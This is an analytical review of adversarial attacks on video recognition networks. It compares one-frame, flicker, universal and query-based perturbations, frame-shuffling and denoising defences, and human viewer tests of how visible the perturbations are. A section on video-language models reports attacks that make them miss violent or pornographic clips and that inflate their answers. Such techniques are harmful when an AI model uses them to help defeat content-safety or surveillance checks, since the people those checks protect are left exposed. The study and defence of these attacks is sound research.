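Li and colleagues report rates for one chosen action, and their perturbation loses some strength because it is designed to leave other actions correctly classified. The other two attacks try to cause errors on every action. When calculating fooling rates, Pony and colleagues exclude videos that the network already misclassifies, Li and colleagues include them (up to 12.9% of target clips), and Hwang and colleagues don't mention removing them. Classifying 27 gestures with C3D is also a different task from classifying 400 actions with I3D, where a wrong label is often close to the right one.

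Which attack makes the smallest change depends on how the change is measured. Li and colleagues set the lowest limit on the change to any one pixel. But averaged over all 32 frames, Hwang and colleagues' limit is only four to eight grey levels per frame, less than Li and colleagues' ten. Flicker has by far the largest average, about 46 grey levels, yet it adds no texture to the picture.

### From mislabelled clips to missed actions

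These fooling rates are per clip, but the user of a live system cares whether it reports an action that lasts for many clips. Suppose a fall spans ten clips and the attack has an independent 84% chance of fooling the recognizer on each. The chance that it fools the recognizer on all ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%, so a system that raises the alarm after a single correct clip would still catch the fall about 83% of the time. A system that requires six correct clips out of ten would almost always miss it.

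Real windows overlap, so their errors tend to occur together, and complete misses should be more common than 17%. Smoothing the scores, as Li and colleagues describe for real-time systems, makes a recognizer behave more like the six-out-of-ten rule, so it may help the attacker once most windows fail. Li and colleagues measured their fooling rates on individual clips at different offsets, before any smoothing. Pony and colleagues' ironing example follows the recognizer's output continuously, and the correct label stays suppressed while the lamp plays its pattern, but the pattern was made for that scene.

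## Fooling rates when the model is unknown, newer or defended

Most of the fooling rates so far come from attackers who had the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a different network, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. The attacker can also send altered clips to the target and use the labels it returns to guide the attack.

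Universal perturbations suit the surrogate approach because the attacker can compute them before accessing the target. *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier attacks, which inject two-dimensional patterns into the frames, may change a video more than necessary because they ignore how its features develop over time. Its method, U3D, tunes a noise generator to produce one perturbation for all videos, according to *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023). Kim and colleagues did not include U3D in their comparison of black-box methods, so it has no fooling rate directly comparable with those below.

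### Perturbations from an image network

Kim and colleagues use a still-image network as the surrogate. It was trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and has never processed a video. The perturbation has 32 frames, δ₁ to δ₃₂, with ε = 16, and the attacker repeats it to cover the whole video. This is not a single-frame attack, because it changes every frame.

For an image x and perturbation frame δₙ, the method minimises

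$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} S\big(F(x+\eta_k),\,F(x+\delta_n)\big)\;+\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}} S\big(F(x+\delta_n),\,F(x+\delta_{n+j})\big)$$

F(x) is the feature vector that one layer of the image network computes for x. S is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each ηₖ is random noise within the same limit of 16. Lowering the first sum makes the features of the perturbed image differ from those of the same image with random noise. Lowering the second makes the image's features differ when neighbouring frames of the perturbation are added to it. Consecutive frames of ordinary video have very similar features, and the perturbation is meant to make them dissimilar.

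The algorithm goes through 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using each to update one perturbation frame in order from δ₁ to δ₃₂ and then starting again at δ₁, so each frame receives about 312 updates. It requires no videos or video network.

The targets were 50-layer and 101-layer versions of three designs: SlowFast, the non-local network of Wang and colleagues, and the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN). The table shows fooling rates on UCF101. For the first three rows, Kim and colleagues used I-FGSM on one of the video networks to compute a universal perturbation of all frames. The last row gives the share of unaltered videos that each network mislabels.

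| Perturbation computed on | SlowFast-50 | SlowFast-101 | TPN-50 | TPN-101 | Non-local-50 | Non-local-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-101 | 48.7% | 98.9% | 13.4% | 8.6% | 21.2% | 14.1% |
| TPN-101 | 17.6% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 94.5% | 26.8% | 27.0% |
| Non-local-101 | 19.2% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 56.2% | 98.0% |
| Image network | 49.0% | 37.0% | 65.4% | 47.7% | 49.4% | 63.3% |
| No perturbation | 8.3% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 6.4% | 13.1% | 11.6% |

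A perturbation that fools the network it was made on for 94% to 99% of videos can be almost useless against another design. For example, the perturbation made on SlowFast-101 raises TPN-101's error rate only from 6.4% to 8.6%. Between networks of the same design, perturbations transfer better for SlowFast and the non-local network, at about 50%, but poorly for TPN.

Several of the lowest fooling rates are close to the networks' error rates without an attack. This suggests that Kim and colleagues count videos the networks already mislabel, since otherwise the weakest perturbations should have rates near zero. Counting them matters more on Kinetics-400 than on UCF101, because the six networks mislabel an average of 28.6% of unaltered Kinetics-400 videos. The perturbation from the image network had an average fooling rate of 79.3% on that dataset. If this includes all the existing errors, the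 perturbation fooled the networks on about 71% of the videos they had labelled correctly. The same correction lowers the UCF101 average from 52.0% to about 47%.

These are still the highest average rates in the comparison. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the second sum in the formula. An adapted earlier image-based attack without that sum averaged 65.9% on Kinetics-400 and 30.5% on UCF101, but it also lacks the random noise ηₖ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second sum. In a better test that held computation constant, making neighbouring frames dissimilar raised the fooling rate considerably more than adding more noise samples did.

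The average fooling rate also depends on the image network used. It was 79.3% with ResNet-101, 73.4% with VGG16 and 64.8% with SqueezeNet. Shifting the perturbation by one to eight frames hardly changed the fooling rate.

The first three rows of the table suggest that the one-frame attack would transfer poorly. Perturbing 32 frames using SlowFast-101 barely affects TPN-101, so perturbing a single frame will probably do no better at the same ε. The attacker would also have to guess which frame to perturb, since the best target in I3D, the 31st frame, never enters SlowFast's Slow pathway. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* doesn't report a transfer rate for the one-frame attack, so it doesn't test this prediction.

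### Learning from the target's answers

*TenAd* attacks a C3D model that returns only its top label. The difficulty is the number of values to choose. A clip of 16 frames at 112×112 pixels has 602,112 of them, and each query reveals very little. *TenAd* therefore builds the perturbation from four short lists. The change at column w, row h, colour channel c and frame t is

$$E(w,h,c,t) = \lambda\, a_w\, b_h\, c_c\, d_t$$

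The lists have 112, 112, 3 and 16 entries, so the attacker chooses only 243 numbers. Every frame receives the same grid-like pattern at a strength set by dₜ. *TenAd* perturbs all 16 frames, but it would be a one-frame attack if all but one of the dₜ were required to be zero.

*TenAd* also reran three older black-box attacks on C3D: the heuristic attack, the attack that chooses frames by reinforcement learning, and VBAD, which perturbs the whole clip. The second column gives the number of values each attack may alter, converted into whole frames.

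| Attack | Values altered, in frames (UCF101 / HMDB51) | Queries, UCF101 | Fooling rate, UCF101 | Queries, HMDB51 | Fooling rate, HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TenAd | 16 / 16 | 22 | 98.1% | 22 | 99.2% |
| Heuristic | 2 / 4 | 53,596 | 97.5% | 5,948 | 99.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 / 6 | 4,474 | 86.9% | 3,329 | 96.3% |
| VBAD | 16 / 16 | 71,481 | 87.0% | 68,584 | 95.0% |

The heuristic attack is the closest to a black-box version of the one-frame attack. It alters as many values as two frames contain, but may spread them over more than two frames because it also selects regions within frames. An attacker who needs more than 50,000 queries per video would also be easy to notice.

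*TenAd*'s fooling rates mean little without the size of the change. For a given direction, the method searches for the smallest λ that changes the label and sets no upper limit on λ, so a high fooling rate is almost guaranteed. The size of λ matters more, and the average change was about 4.3 grey levels per value on UCF101 and 4.6 on HMDB51.

Twenty-two queries is surprisingly few, enough for roughly one step of the optimisation. Each step compares the smallest successful λ for the current direction with those for four slightly altered directions, and each of these five values requires its own search, with several runs of the network. Either the starting direction is already good enough for most videos, or the count covers searches rather than runs of the network.

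### A pattern that needs no queries

*FeatureFool* uses no queries. It takes any video, finds the frame with the most motion and passes the clip through a 3D network. Then it computes which pixels of that frame contributed positively to the network's features. The resulting map looks like a rough drawing of the scene. It is used to perturb every frame of the victim's video, so this is not a one-frame attack either.

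The main tests in *FeatureFool* used 100 correctly classified videos from each of three datasets, and the fooling rate was 70% to 74% on C3D and I3D. The paper describes these tests as black-box, but their results match those for a map taken from the victim network. When the map came from the other network, the rate was 64% to 68%, which is the better estimate for an attacker without the weights. The drop is small given the standard error of nearly five percentage points with 100 videos per test, but it appeared in all six pairs.

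The attacks may also have succeeded partly because the victim models were weak. The I3D models labelled only 61.7% of UCF101 videos and 47.9% of HMDB51 videos correctly before any attack. Excluding the misclassified videos from the test set doesn't remove this problem, because a weak model may have low confidence even in its correct labels.

The rates above are for an attack strength of 0.4, on a scale that ends at 1. The attack fooled the networks on 19% to 30% of videos at a strength of 0.1, and on 95% to 97% at 1.

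### Video-language models

A video-language model answers questions about a video in free text. It combines a network that turns frames into features, usually a transformer, with a large language model. Its answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, so each study has to define what counts as a successful attack.

*FeatureFool* tested two such models, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, on 60 clips of violence, crime or pornography. Each model was asked whether a clip contained such content, and the attack succeeded if the model failed to recognise it. The attack succeeded 76.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 and 71.3% on ShareGPT4Video. A weak rival attack succeeded only 11.3% and 12.5% of the time on the same clips, so unless it made recognition easier, the models miss few of the clips when they are unaltered.

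These results are for a pattern applied to every frame. An attack that alters only a few frames can fail even against a model that is not robust, because the model may never receive those frames. A video-language model typically takes a small number of frames from a long video. If it takes 16 evenly spaced frames out of 300, it receives a given altered frame about 5% of the time. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) points out that some models sample evenly while others look for scene changes or learn which frames matter, so altering specific frames may fail against a model that selects others.

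*VidDoS* (2026) adds that these models average over time, which filters out faint perturbations specific to single frames. Its attack is a universal patch that makes the model write much longer answers. Video-LLaVA produced about 463 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 31. The older attacks in the comparison wasted a negligible amount of computation, but a frame-specific perturbation could still have made the answers wrong without making them longer.

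In contrast, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) perturbed a small fraction of each video's frames in *FMM-Attack* and report that video-language models then gave wrong or garbled answers. The findings are compatible if that attack altered frames that the models received. For a one-frame attack, knowing how the target samples frames could matter more than knowing its weights.

None of these studies tests Hwang and colleagues' one-frame attack on a video-language model or an action-recognition transformer. Kim and colleagues' non-local networks are the nearest substitute, because their added blocks resemble self-attention. They were the hardest of the six networks to fool on Kinetics-400, with fooling rates of 67% to 68%, but one of them was the second easiest on UCF101.

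### Shuffling the frames

In these studies, only the research group that developed the one-frame attack reran it, to test a defence. Hwang and colleagues noticed that recognizers rely on motion less than expected. When the frames are shuffled, a horse on a farm still reveals the action, but eating chips in front of a bare wall becomes harder to recognise. Perturbations are more sensitive to frame order, because each frame's pattern works best at the position for which the attacker computed it.

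The temporal shuffling defence builds a new clip in blocks of h₂ frames. For the block that starts at position t, it picks a random starting point up to h₁ frames before or after t in the original clip, but never t itself, and copies h₂ consecutive frames from there. Unlike a true shuffle, this can repeat some frames and omit others. The recognizer classifies ten clips made this way and combines the results, which takes ten times the computation of classifying one.

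The researchers tuned h₁ and h₂ for each network and chose h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4 for I3D. With these values, the algorithm's last block begins at position 29 and copies frames starting at 26, 27 or 28. Only the copy starting at frame 28 includes a perturbed 31st frame, which it puts at position 32. The previous block has a one in six chance of including the 31st frame, which it would put at position 28. The perturbed frame is therefore missing from five out of nine shuffled clips. In the others, it sits where I3D's first layers give it almost no weight or none.

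The same calculation gives the following results for the other networks, assuming the attack used the positions that worked best before. X3D has no recorded best position, but its result is the same for every frame.

| Network | h₁, h₂ | Clips without the perturbed frame | Where it can land |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, frame 31 | 3, 4 | 56% | Never at a vulnerable position |
| SlowFast, frame 29 | 2, 2 | 19% | Never at a vulnerable position |
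| ir-CSN, frame 1 | 16, 2 | 71% | Positions 3 to 17 |
| X3D, any frame | 16, 1 | 36% | Any position but its own |

Hwang and colleagues tested the defence on the 1,900 videos from their still-clip experiments. The table gives the share of correct labels. The last column is for expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that accounts for the defence by averaging the gradient over many random versions of it.

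| Network | Defence | No attack | I-FGSM, all frames | One-frame attack | Flickering attack | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | None | 100% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 29.3% | 5.5% |
| | Shuffling | 97.7% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 82.8% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | None | 100% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 36.1% | 7.9% |
| | Shuffling | 95.9% | 89.1% | 95.4% | 80.4% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | None | 100% | 8.3% | 9.9% | 31.9% | 13.2% |
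| | Shuffling | 88.1% | 70.3% | 86.5% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| X3D | None | 100% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.2% |
| | Shuffling | 90.8% | 37.6% | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52.2% |

On three of the four networks, the one-frame attack loses nearly all its effect. I3D classifies as many videos correctly with the attack as without it. Hwang and colleagues don't state the ε for this test, but the rates without a defence match their earlier rates at ε = 8.

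The SlowFast result also suggests that the attack works through the Slow pathway. The perturbed frame is still present in about 81% of the shuffled clips, but it never enters that pathway, and the attack fails. This result does not replace the missing test of the two pathways, because the pattern has also moved to a different position.

Even with the defence, X3D misclassifies more than half the videos. A perturbed frame remains in 64% of its shuffled clips, sometimes in several copies, and perturbations in this network transfer well between nearby positions.

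Shuffling lowers accuracy on unaltered videos by two percentage points for I3D, four for SlowFast, nine for X3D and 12 for ir-CSN. The networks had classified all 1,900 videos correctly in normal order, so shuffling could only lower accuracy. On a full test set it might also correct a few errors, so the net loss could be somewhat smaller.

### An attacker who expects the shuffling

EOT did worse than plain I-FGSM on all four shuffled networks, although it should be the hardest test because it takes the type of defence into account. On X3D, 52.2% of labels stayed correct under EOT and only 37.6% under I-FGSM. An attacker who knows about a defence can ignore that knowledge and run the ordinary attack, so a properly optimised informed attack cannot be weaker than the ordinary one. Hwang and colleagues suggest there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover. That may explain why this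 version of EOT failed, but it doesn't show that every informed attack would fail.

Such an attacker could more simply put the same pattern on every frame, so that shuffling the frames leaves the perturbation unchanged. Hwang and colleagues had found constant patterns effective on unshuffled clips but did not test them against their defence. *FeatureFool* ran a similar test with its single pattern on all frames. Shuffling reduced its fooling rate by only four to nine percentage points, to between 62% and 66%.

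The same study tested a second defence, Defense Patterns, which adds its own learned pattern to push a perturbed video back to the correct class. With this defence, fooling rates were still 64% to 68%. *FeatureFool* did not adapt its pattern to either defence, so an attacker who did might fool the model more often.

Shuffling still seriously hinders the one-frame attack. An attacker who has to change every frame loses the advantage of changing only one. An attacker who knows about the shuffling could try other positions or optimise the one-frame pattern over many shuffles, but Hwang and colleagues report no such test. They also did not test universal one-frame patterns, which use larger changes and keep some of their effect at other positions.

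### Adding noise, removing noise and retraining

Hwang and colleagues compared shuffling with two defences from image recognition. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input so that the network no longer responds to the exact pattern. Denoised smoothing also removes noise before classification, which is a simple form of purification. The table shows the share of correct labels.

| Network | Noise added: no attack | Noise added: one-frame attack | Denoised: no attack | Denoised: one-frame attack | Denoised: EOT |
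|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 77.9% | 42.5% | 88.3% | 63.3% | 31.1% |
| SlowFast | 77.8% | 55.5% | 92.2% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
| ir-CSN | 75.8% | 51.7% | 89.3% | 74.3% | 37.4% |
| X3D | 80.9% | 62.3% | 90.1% | 81.3% | 74.4% |

Denoising recovers most of the videos under the one-frame attack and is the best single defence for X3D, but testing it against an uninformed attacker is not enough. When the attacker took the denoising into account, accuracy fell below 40% on three of the four networks (last column). That attack was not limited to one frame, so these rates indicate how reliable the defence is in general, not how well it would hold against an informed one-frame attack.

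Combining the defences helped X3D most. With shuffling and denoising, its accuracy under the one-frame attack was 77.7%, compared with 48.3% for shuffling alone, but its accuracy on unaltered videos fell to 79.3%.

The comparison leaves out adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed clips with their correct labels. To defend against one-frame attacks, the training clips would have to include perturbations at many frame positions, because a network trained only against its current weak frames might become vulnerable at others. Unlike shuffling, adversarial training changes the network's weights, so an informed attacker would have to compute new perturbations on the retrained network. A fair test would use those rather than the old ones.

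### Spotting a lone altered frame

Changing only one frame also makes the attack easier to detect. *TenAd* argues that a perturbed frame may look normal on its own but stand out next to its unaltered neighbours, and shows an example from the reinforcement-learning attack. The argument is about human viewers, but it applies at least as well to software.

A simple detector could subtract the average of the two neighbouring frames from each frame and measure the standard deviation of what remains. If the camera is still and its noise has a standard deviation of two grey levels, the result is about 2.4. Moving every pixel in one frame up or down by 8 levels raises the result for that frame to about 8.4, and changes of only 2 levels raise it to about 3.2. In a frame with tens of thousands of pixels, chance alone would almost never produce even the smaller rise.

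In real footage, cuts, camera flashes and fast movement also make a frame differ from its neighbours, and compression leaves some frames sharper than others. A detector would have to tolerate these differences without missing the faintest perturbations. This calculation shows that the information needed for detection is present, but it doesn't show how often a working detector would succeed. Neither *TenAd* nor Hwang and colleagues tested such a detector.

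An attacker who expects such a check would again do better to alter more frames. If two neighbouring frames carry the same pattern, subtracting one from the other cancels it, so the detector would miss the pattern in *FeatureFool*. Pony and colleagues penalise abrupt changes between frames, which should also make their flicker harder to catch this way. Kim and colleagues' perturbation would be easy to catch, because it works by making neighbouring frames dissimilar. They measured this dissimilarity with an ordinary image network, and a defender could do the same.

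## Tests with human viewers

A detector can subtract neighbouring frames, but someone watching at normal speed has only a moment to notice the altered frame. Wei et al., Mu et al. and Li et al. judged the visibility of their perturbations by looking at sample frames themselves. Hwang et al. showed theirs to 15 participants, using a method adapted from television engineering.

### How television engineers test picture quality

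The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes rules for viewer tests under the number BT.500. ITU approved the current edition, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images*, on 28 May 2023. Hwang and colleagues cite the 2012 edition, but the method they adapted works the same way in both.

In the double-stimulus impairment scale method, viewers watch the original for ten seconds, a grey screen for three, and then the version under test for ten. They grade the second version while keeping the first in mind. The grades are 5 (imperceptible), 4 (perceptible, but not annoying), 3 (slightly annoying), 2 (annoying) and 1 (very annoying). Some of the versions under test are the unaltered original. If the impairments are very small or the pictures move, the organisers can show each pair twice before asking for a grade.

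The ITU asks for at least 15 viewers with normal eyesight and colour vision, none of them closely involved in developing the system under test. It says the number needed depends on how sensitive the method is and how large an effect the researchers expect. A panel of 15 may therefore be too few to detect a small effect.

The scale works best when impairments range from invisible to very annoying, so that the grades average close to 3. It is less suited to testing whether people can see a change at all. For that, ITU (2012) listed forced-choice methods, which were still under study at the time. In these methods, viewers must pick the altered version from a pair, even if they are guessing.

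### Fifteen viewers and 48 perturbed videos

Hwang and colleagues perturbed one frame in each of four videos. They did this separately for three models (I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN) at four values of ε (2, 4, 8 and 16), which gave 48 perturbed videos. Their procedure differed from the ITU's in several ways.

| | ITU's method | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Original first | Random |
| Length of each video | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
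| Between the two videos | Grey screen | Grey screen |
| Answer | One of five grades | Whether the viewer notices a difference |
| Number of viewers | At least 15 | 15 |

Hwang and colleagues also showed viewers pairs of identical originals. How often viewers reported a difference between these gave the false-alarm rate, which the researchers call the baseline. In another part of the test, viewers compared each perturbed frame with its original as still images shown for two seconds each. For comparison, the researchers included videos altered by their own implementation of Pony and colleagues' flickering attack, which changes the colour of every frame.

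Viewers noticed the perturbation in still frames more often as ε grew. When the same frames played within a video, viewers reported differences less often than they did for identical pairs. They noticed the flicker easily.

Hwang and colleagues show the overall rates only in a plot but give exact rates for two examples. In the first, for I3D, the detection rates were 0.13, 0.40, 0.87 and 0.87 for the still frames and 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.00 for the videos. All are multiples of 1/15, so each viewer evidently judged each item once. The second example appears to be for SlowFast, which Hwang and colleagues name in the caption in the paper's first version.

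| ε | I3D, still frame | I3D, video | SlowFast, still frame | SlowFast, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| 4 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 8 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| 16 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

At ε = 8, the one-frame attack fools I3D on 99% of clips. In the I3D example at this ε, 13 viewers noticed the perturbation in the still frame, but only one reported a difference in the video. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, so this is good evidence that playing the video hides a perturbation that is easy to see in a still frame. At ε = 2, few viewers noticed the perturbation even in the still frame. The two who reported a difference there may have been mistaken, and Hwang and colleagues report a baseline only for videos.

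The still-frame results also suggest that researchers judging from sample frames may underestimate how readily other people see a perturbation. Li and colleagues call a perturbation of up to 10 grey levels quasi-imperceptible, but 13 of 15 viewers in this test noticed one of up to 8. The comparison is imperfect because the two patterns differ and the viewers had the original for comparison.

### What 15 answers can rule out

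None of the 15 viewers reported a difference in the I3D video at ε = 16. Suppose that in a very large test, a share p of viewers would report one. The chance that all 15 members of a panel answer "no" is then (1 − p)¹⁵, which equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

With zero detections in 15 answers, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 18%, at one-sided 95% confidence. With one detection, it could be as high as about 28%.

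The overall rates are based on more data, with 180 answers across 12 videos for each value of ε. But the answers all come from the same 15 people, so the extra ones reveal little about what other viewers can see. If one person in ten could reliably see such flashes, a panel of 15 would have about a one in five chance of including none of them. Leaving out such people matters because in a control room with several operators, only one has to notice the flash.

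The test also used only four source videos. The ITU recommends at least four when the result depends on the content, with half of them "critical", meaning likely to expose the impairment. For a flash of noise, a critical video might be a steady shot of a plain wall, because texture and movement would make the noise harder to see. Hwang and colleagues do not say what their four videos show.

They also do not specify the screen or the viewing distance. Distance matters for fine noise because a viewer who sits far enough away cannot distinguish neighbouring pixels. The ITU defines the optimal distance as the one at which adjacent pixels are a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is 3.2 picture heights for a 1,920×1,080 picture. Viewers who sat much farther away would have missed detail that others could see.

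### Sensitivity and response bias

A detection rate depends on viewers' sensitivity (how well they can distinguish an altered pair from an identical one) and their response bias (how readily they answer "yes"). Signal detection theory, a standard model in perception research, separates the two. It assumes that every pair gives the viewer an impression of difference whose strength varies at random from trial to trial.

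For identical pairs, these impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For altered pairs, the curve has the same shape but its centre is at d′, the viewer's sensitivity. The viewer answers "yes" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity then follows from the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, d′ is 0 and the viewer can't tell the pairs apart.

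Two viewers can both have a d′ of 1 even if one answers "yes" only when fairly sure and the other does so at the slightest suspicion.

| Viewer | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Suspicious | 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% |

The perturbation is equally visible to both, although one detection rate is more than four times the other. A panel of 15 cautious viewers would have a 29% chance of giving at most one "yes" to a particular video. The rates in the two examples could therefore be low because viewers can partly see the perturbation but hesitate to report it.

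The identical pairs are the right control, and the detection rates would mean little without them. But comparing two low rates requires many answers, and Hwang and colleagues don't state how many identical pairs they showed. Suppose each viewer judged four, or 60 in total, and the observed false-alarm rate and detection rate at one value of ε were both 10%. Even if the answers were independent, the true detection rate could be up to about seven percentage points above the true false-alarm rate, at one-sided 95% confidence.

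A false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 17% correspond to a d′ of about 0.3. On these assumptions, the test could show that most viewers don't see the flash clearly, but it couldn't rule out a slight ability to detect it. Chance also explains detection rates below the false-alarm rate, since a perturbed video can hardly look more like the original than an identical copy does.

The flickering videos may have made viewers more cautious. ITU describes an experiment across four laboratories in which viewers graded a picture higher when most of the others had strong impairments, and lower when most had weak ones. The effect was strongest in the version of the impairment scale that shows each pair twice. If Hwang and colleagues mixed the flickering videos with the one-frame videos, viewers may have come to answer "yes" only to changes as obvious as flicker. This would also lower the false-alarm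 rate, so the comparison would remain fair, but fewer "yes" answers would make it less informative.

Viewers also need to know what to look for, and ITU recommends showing them examples beforehand. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) did this in its still-image survey, first showing participants a highly perturbed example, at ε = 8, and then a barely perturbed one, at ε = 1. Hwang and colleagues do not mention showing examples. Their participants may not have known to watch for a moment of grain, unless they judged the still frames first.

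### Asking which video was altered

In a forced-choice test, viewers can't answer "no difference", so being cautious doesn't lower their score. Viewers who see no difference will be right half the time on average. Some may favour the second video when unsure, but this doesn't affect their average score if the order is random. A success rate reliably above 50% would show that some viewers can see the perturbation, even if they feel they are guessing.

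In a forced choice, the cautious and the suspicious viewer would both be right 76% of the time, because the success rate depends only on d′. In the example with rates of 10% and 17%, the success rate would be 59%. Hwang and colleagues already showed the two videos in random order, so they only needed to ask which one was altered instead of whether they differed.

A forced-choice test still requires enough answers. If 15 viewers judge one pair, at least 12 must choose correctly to beat guessing at the 5% level. With a true success rate of 76%, they would reach 12 only about half the time. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% success rate from guessing requires about 600 answers. The 15 viewers gave 720 answers on the 48 perturbed videos, which would be enough for all four strengths together if the answers were independent, but not for each strength separately.

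A graded scale is also better than a yes-or-no question because it captures weak suspicions. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, uses a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

### What people can see in 33 milliseconds

Hwang and colleagues argue that people can hardly perceive the altered frame because it is on screen for only 33 or 40 milliseconds. But a short duration alone does not make something invisible, since people can see a camera flash that lasts about a millisecond.

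The eye adds up light over a period of up to roughly a tenth of a second, so a faint flash that lasts a third of this period needs about three times the contrast to be as visible as one that lasts the whole period. By this rule, a perturbation of 16 grey levels (ε = 16) in one video frame should be about as visible as one of 5 grey levels in a still image. In the still-frame examples, six to eight of 15 viewers noticed ε = 4 and 13 noticed ε = 8, so about half should have noticed ε = 16 in the video, but at most one did.

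Something besides brevity therefore seems to hide the perturbation. The neighbouring frames could be masking it, since an image is harder to see when another appears in the same place just before or after it. Movement in the scene also changes many pixels, and viewers don't know when to expect the flash. They also have to compare the two videos from memory, with a grey screen shown in between.

Viewers can also see brief pictures despite masking. In rapid-presentation experiments, they watch a stream of unrelated photographs, each replaced by the next after a few hundredths of a second, and can often tell whether the stream included a scene the experimenter had described, such as a boat on a lake. These experiments don't contradict the viewer test, because recognising a new scene is a different task from noticing faint noise on a familiar one. But they show that a frame's short duration isn't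 enough evidence that nobody will notice a change to it.

Hwang and colleagues also argue from perception research that viewers notice artefacts that change over time more readily than purely spatial ones, citing two studies of video quality from 2009 and 2010. They use this against the flickering attack, but a perturbation that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next also changes over time. In the first version of their paper, they cited the same two studies both for this claim and for their proposal that people hardly notice momentary changes in a video.

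The two claims are compatible if repetition makes a change easier to notice, since viewers have many chances to see flicker but only one to see a single flash. Flicker also shifts the brightness or colour of the whole picture, while fine noise lightens some pixels and darkens others, so the average brightness changes little. This would help explain why viewers noticed the flicker so easily. Hwang and colleagues don't state the size of the colour shifts in their flickering videos, so viewers might find Pony and colleagues' faint video-specific patterns harder to notice than the flicker in this test.

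The position of the perturbed frame could also affect whether viewers notice it. For ir-CSN, it is the first frame of the clip. If the three-second videos began where the clip did, viewers saw this frame at the start, when the whole picture was new. In a continuous stream, it would interrupt a scene that viewers were already watching.

### Perturbations stronger than 16 grey levels

The viewer test stopped at ε = 16, half the strength of the weakest universal perturbations. In both examples, detection rates for videos stayed close to zero from ε = 2 to ε = 16 with no upward trend, so the results don't help estimate the strength at which viewers would begin to notice. That threshold could be just above 16 or well above 64.

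The rule about duration and contrast predicts that 32 grey levels in one frame would be about as visible as 11 in a still image, and 64 about as visible as 21. Both equivalents exceed the 8 grey levels that 13 of 15 viewers noticed in still frames, so viewers might notice these single-frame perturbations too. However, the rule predicted too many detections at ε = 16, so it can't establish whether they would.

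Including ε = 32 and ε = 64 would also have shown whether the panel could notice a one-frame perturbation at all. The results for the flickering videos show that viewers were paying attention and could report an obvious change, but not that they would have noticed a strong flash of noise in a single frame. If detections had risen at ε = 64, the low rates at ε = 16 would be more convincing, because the same viewers would have shown that they could detect a one-frame perturbation.

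The attack for unknown timing also repeats the flash, about 11 times in a three-second video at 30 frames per second. If a viewer has a 5% chance of noticing each flash, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Viewers in a single-flash test could easily miss a perturbation that they would notice within seconds when it repeats.

### Watching once and looking closely

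Participants watched each video at normal speed and could not pause it or step through its frames. An investigator who suspects tampering can do both, so the still-frame rates are a better guide to what an investigator would notice. At ε = 8, the perturbation is hardly visible in playback, but most viewers can easily see it in a still frame shown next to the original. An investigator usually has no original, but in a steady shot, comparing the frame with those before and after it would work almost as well.

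In other ways, the participants had an easier task than a security guard would have. They knew there might be a difference, could compare the video with the original and had to concentrate for only three seconds. If they could not notice a single faint flash, a guard watching several screens would be even less likely to. The test is therefore stronger evidence that an ordinary observer would miss a video-specific one-frame attack than that the perturbation is invisible.

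### Viewer studies of other attacks

Viewers detect perturbations much less often when they cannot see the original image. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that interpret still images, participants labelled 50 single images, half of them perturbed, as perturbed or clean. They identified 42% of the perturbed images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. In Hwang and colleagues' two examples, 87% of viewers noticed the perturbation at ε = 8 when comparing a still frame with its original. Differences in the perturbations and pictures may explain some of this gap, but comparing a frame with its original is also an easier task.

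A detection rate of 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the participants called clean images perturbed. If they did so 42% of the time, they were guessing, but if they did so only 5% of the time, they could see many of the perturbations. At ε = 8, they were less accurate on both clean and perturbed images. This indicates lower sensitivity, because if they had only become more reluctant to call images perturbed, their accuracy on clean images would have improved.

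The same study shows that ε alone doesn't determine visibility. Ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. A universal pattern might also be easier or harder to see than a video-specific one with the same ε, so viewers would have to judge the universal pattern itself.

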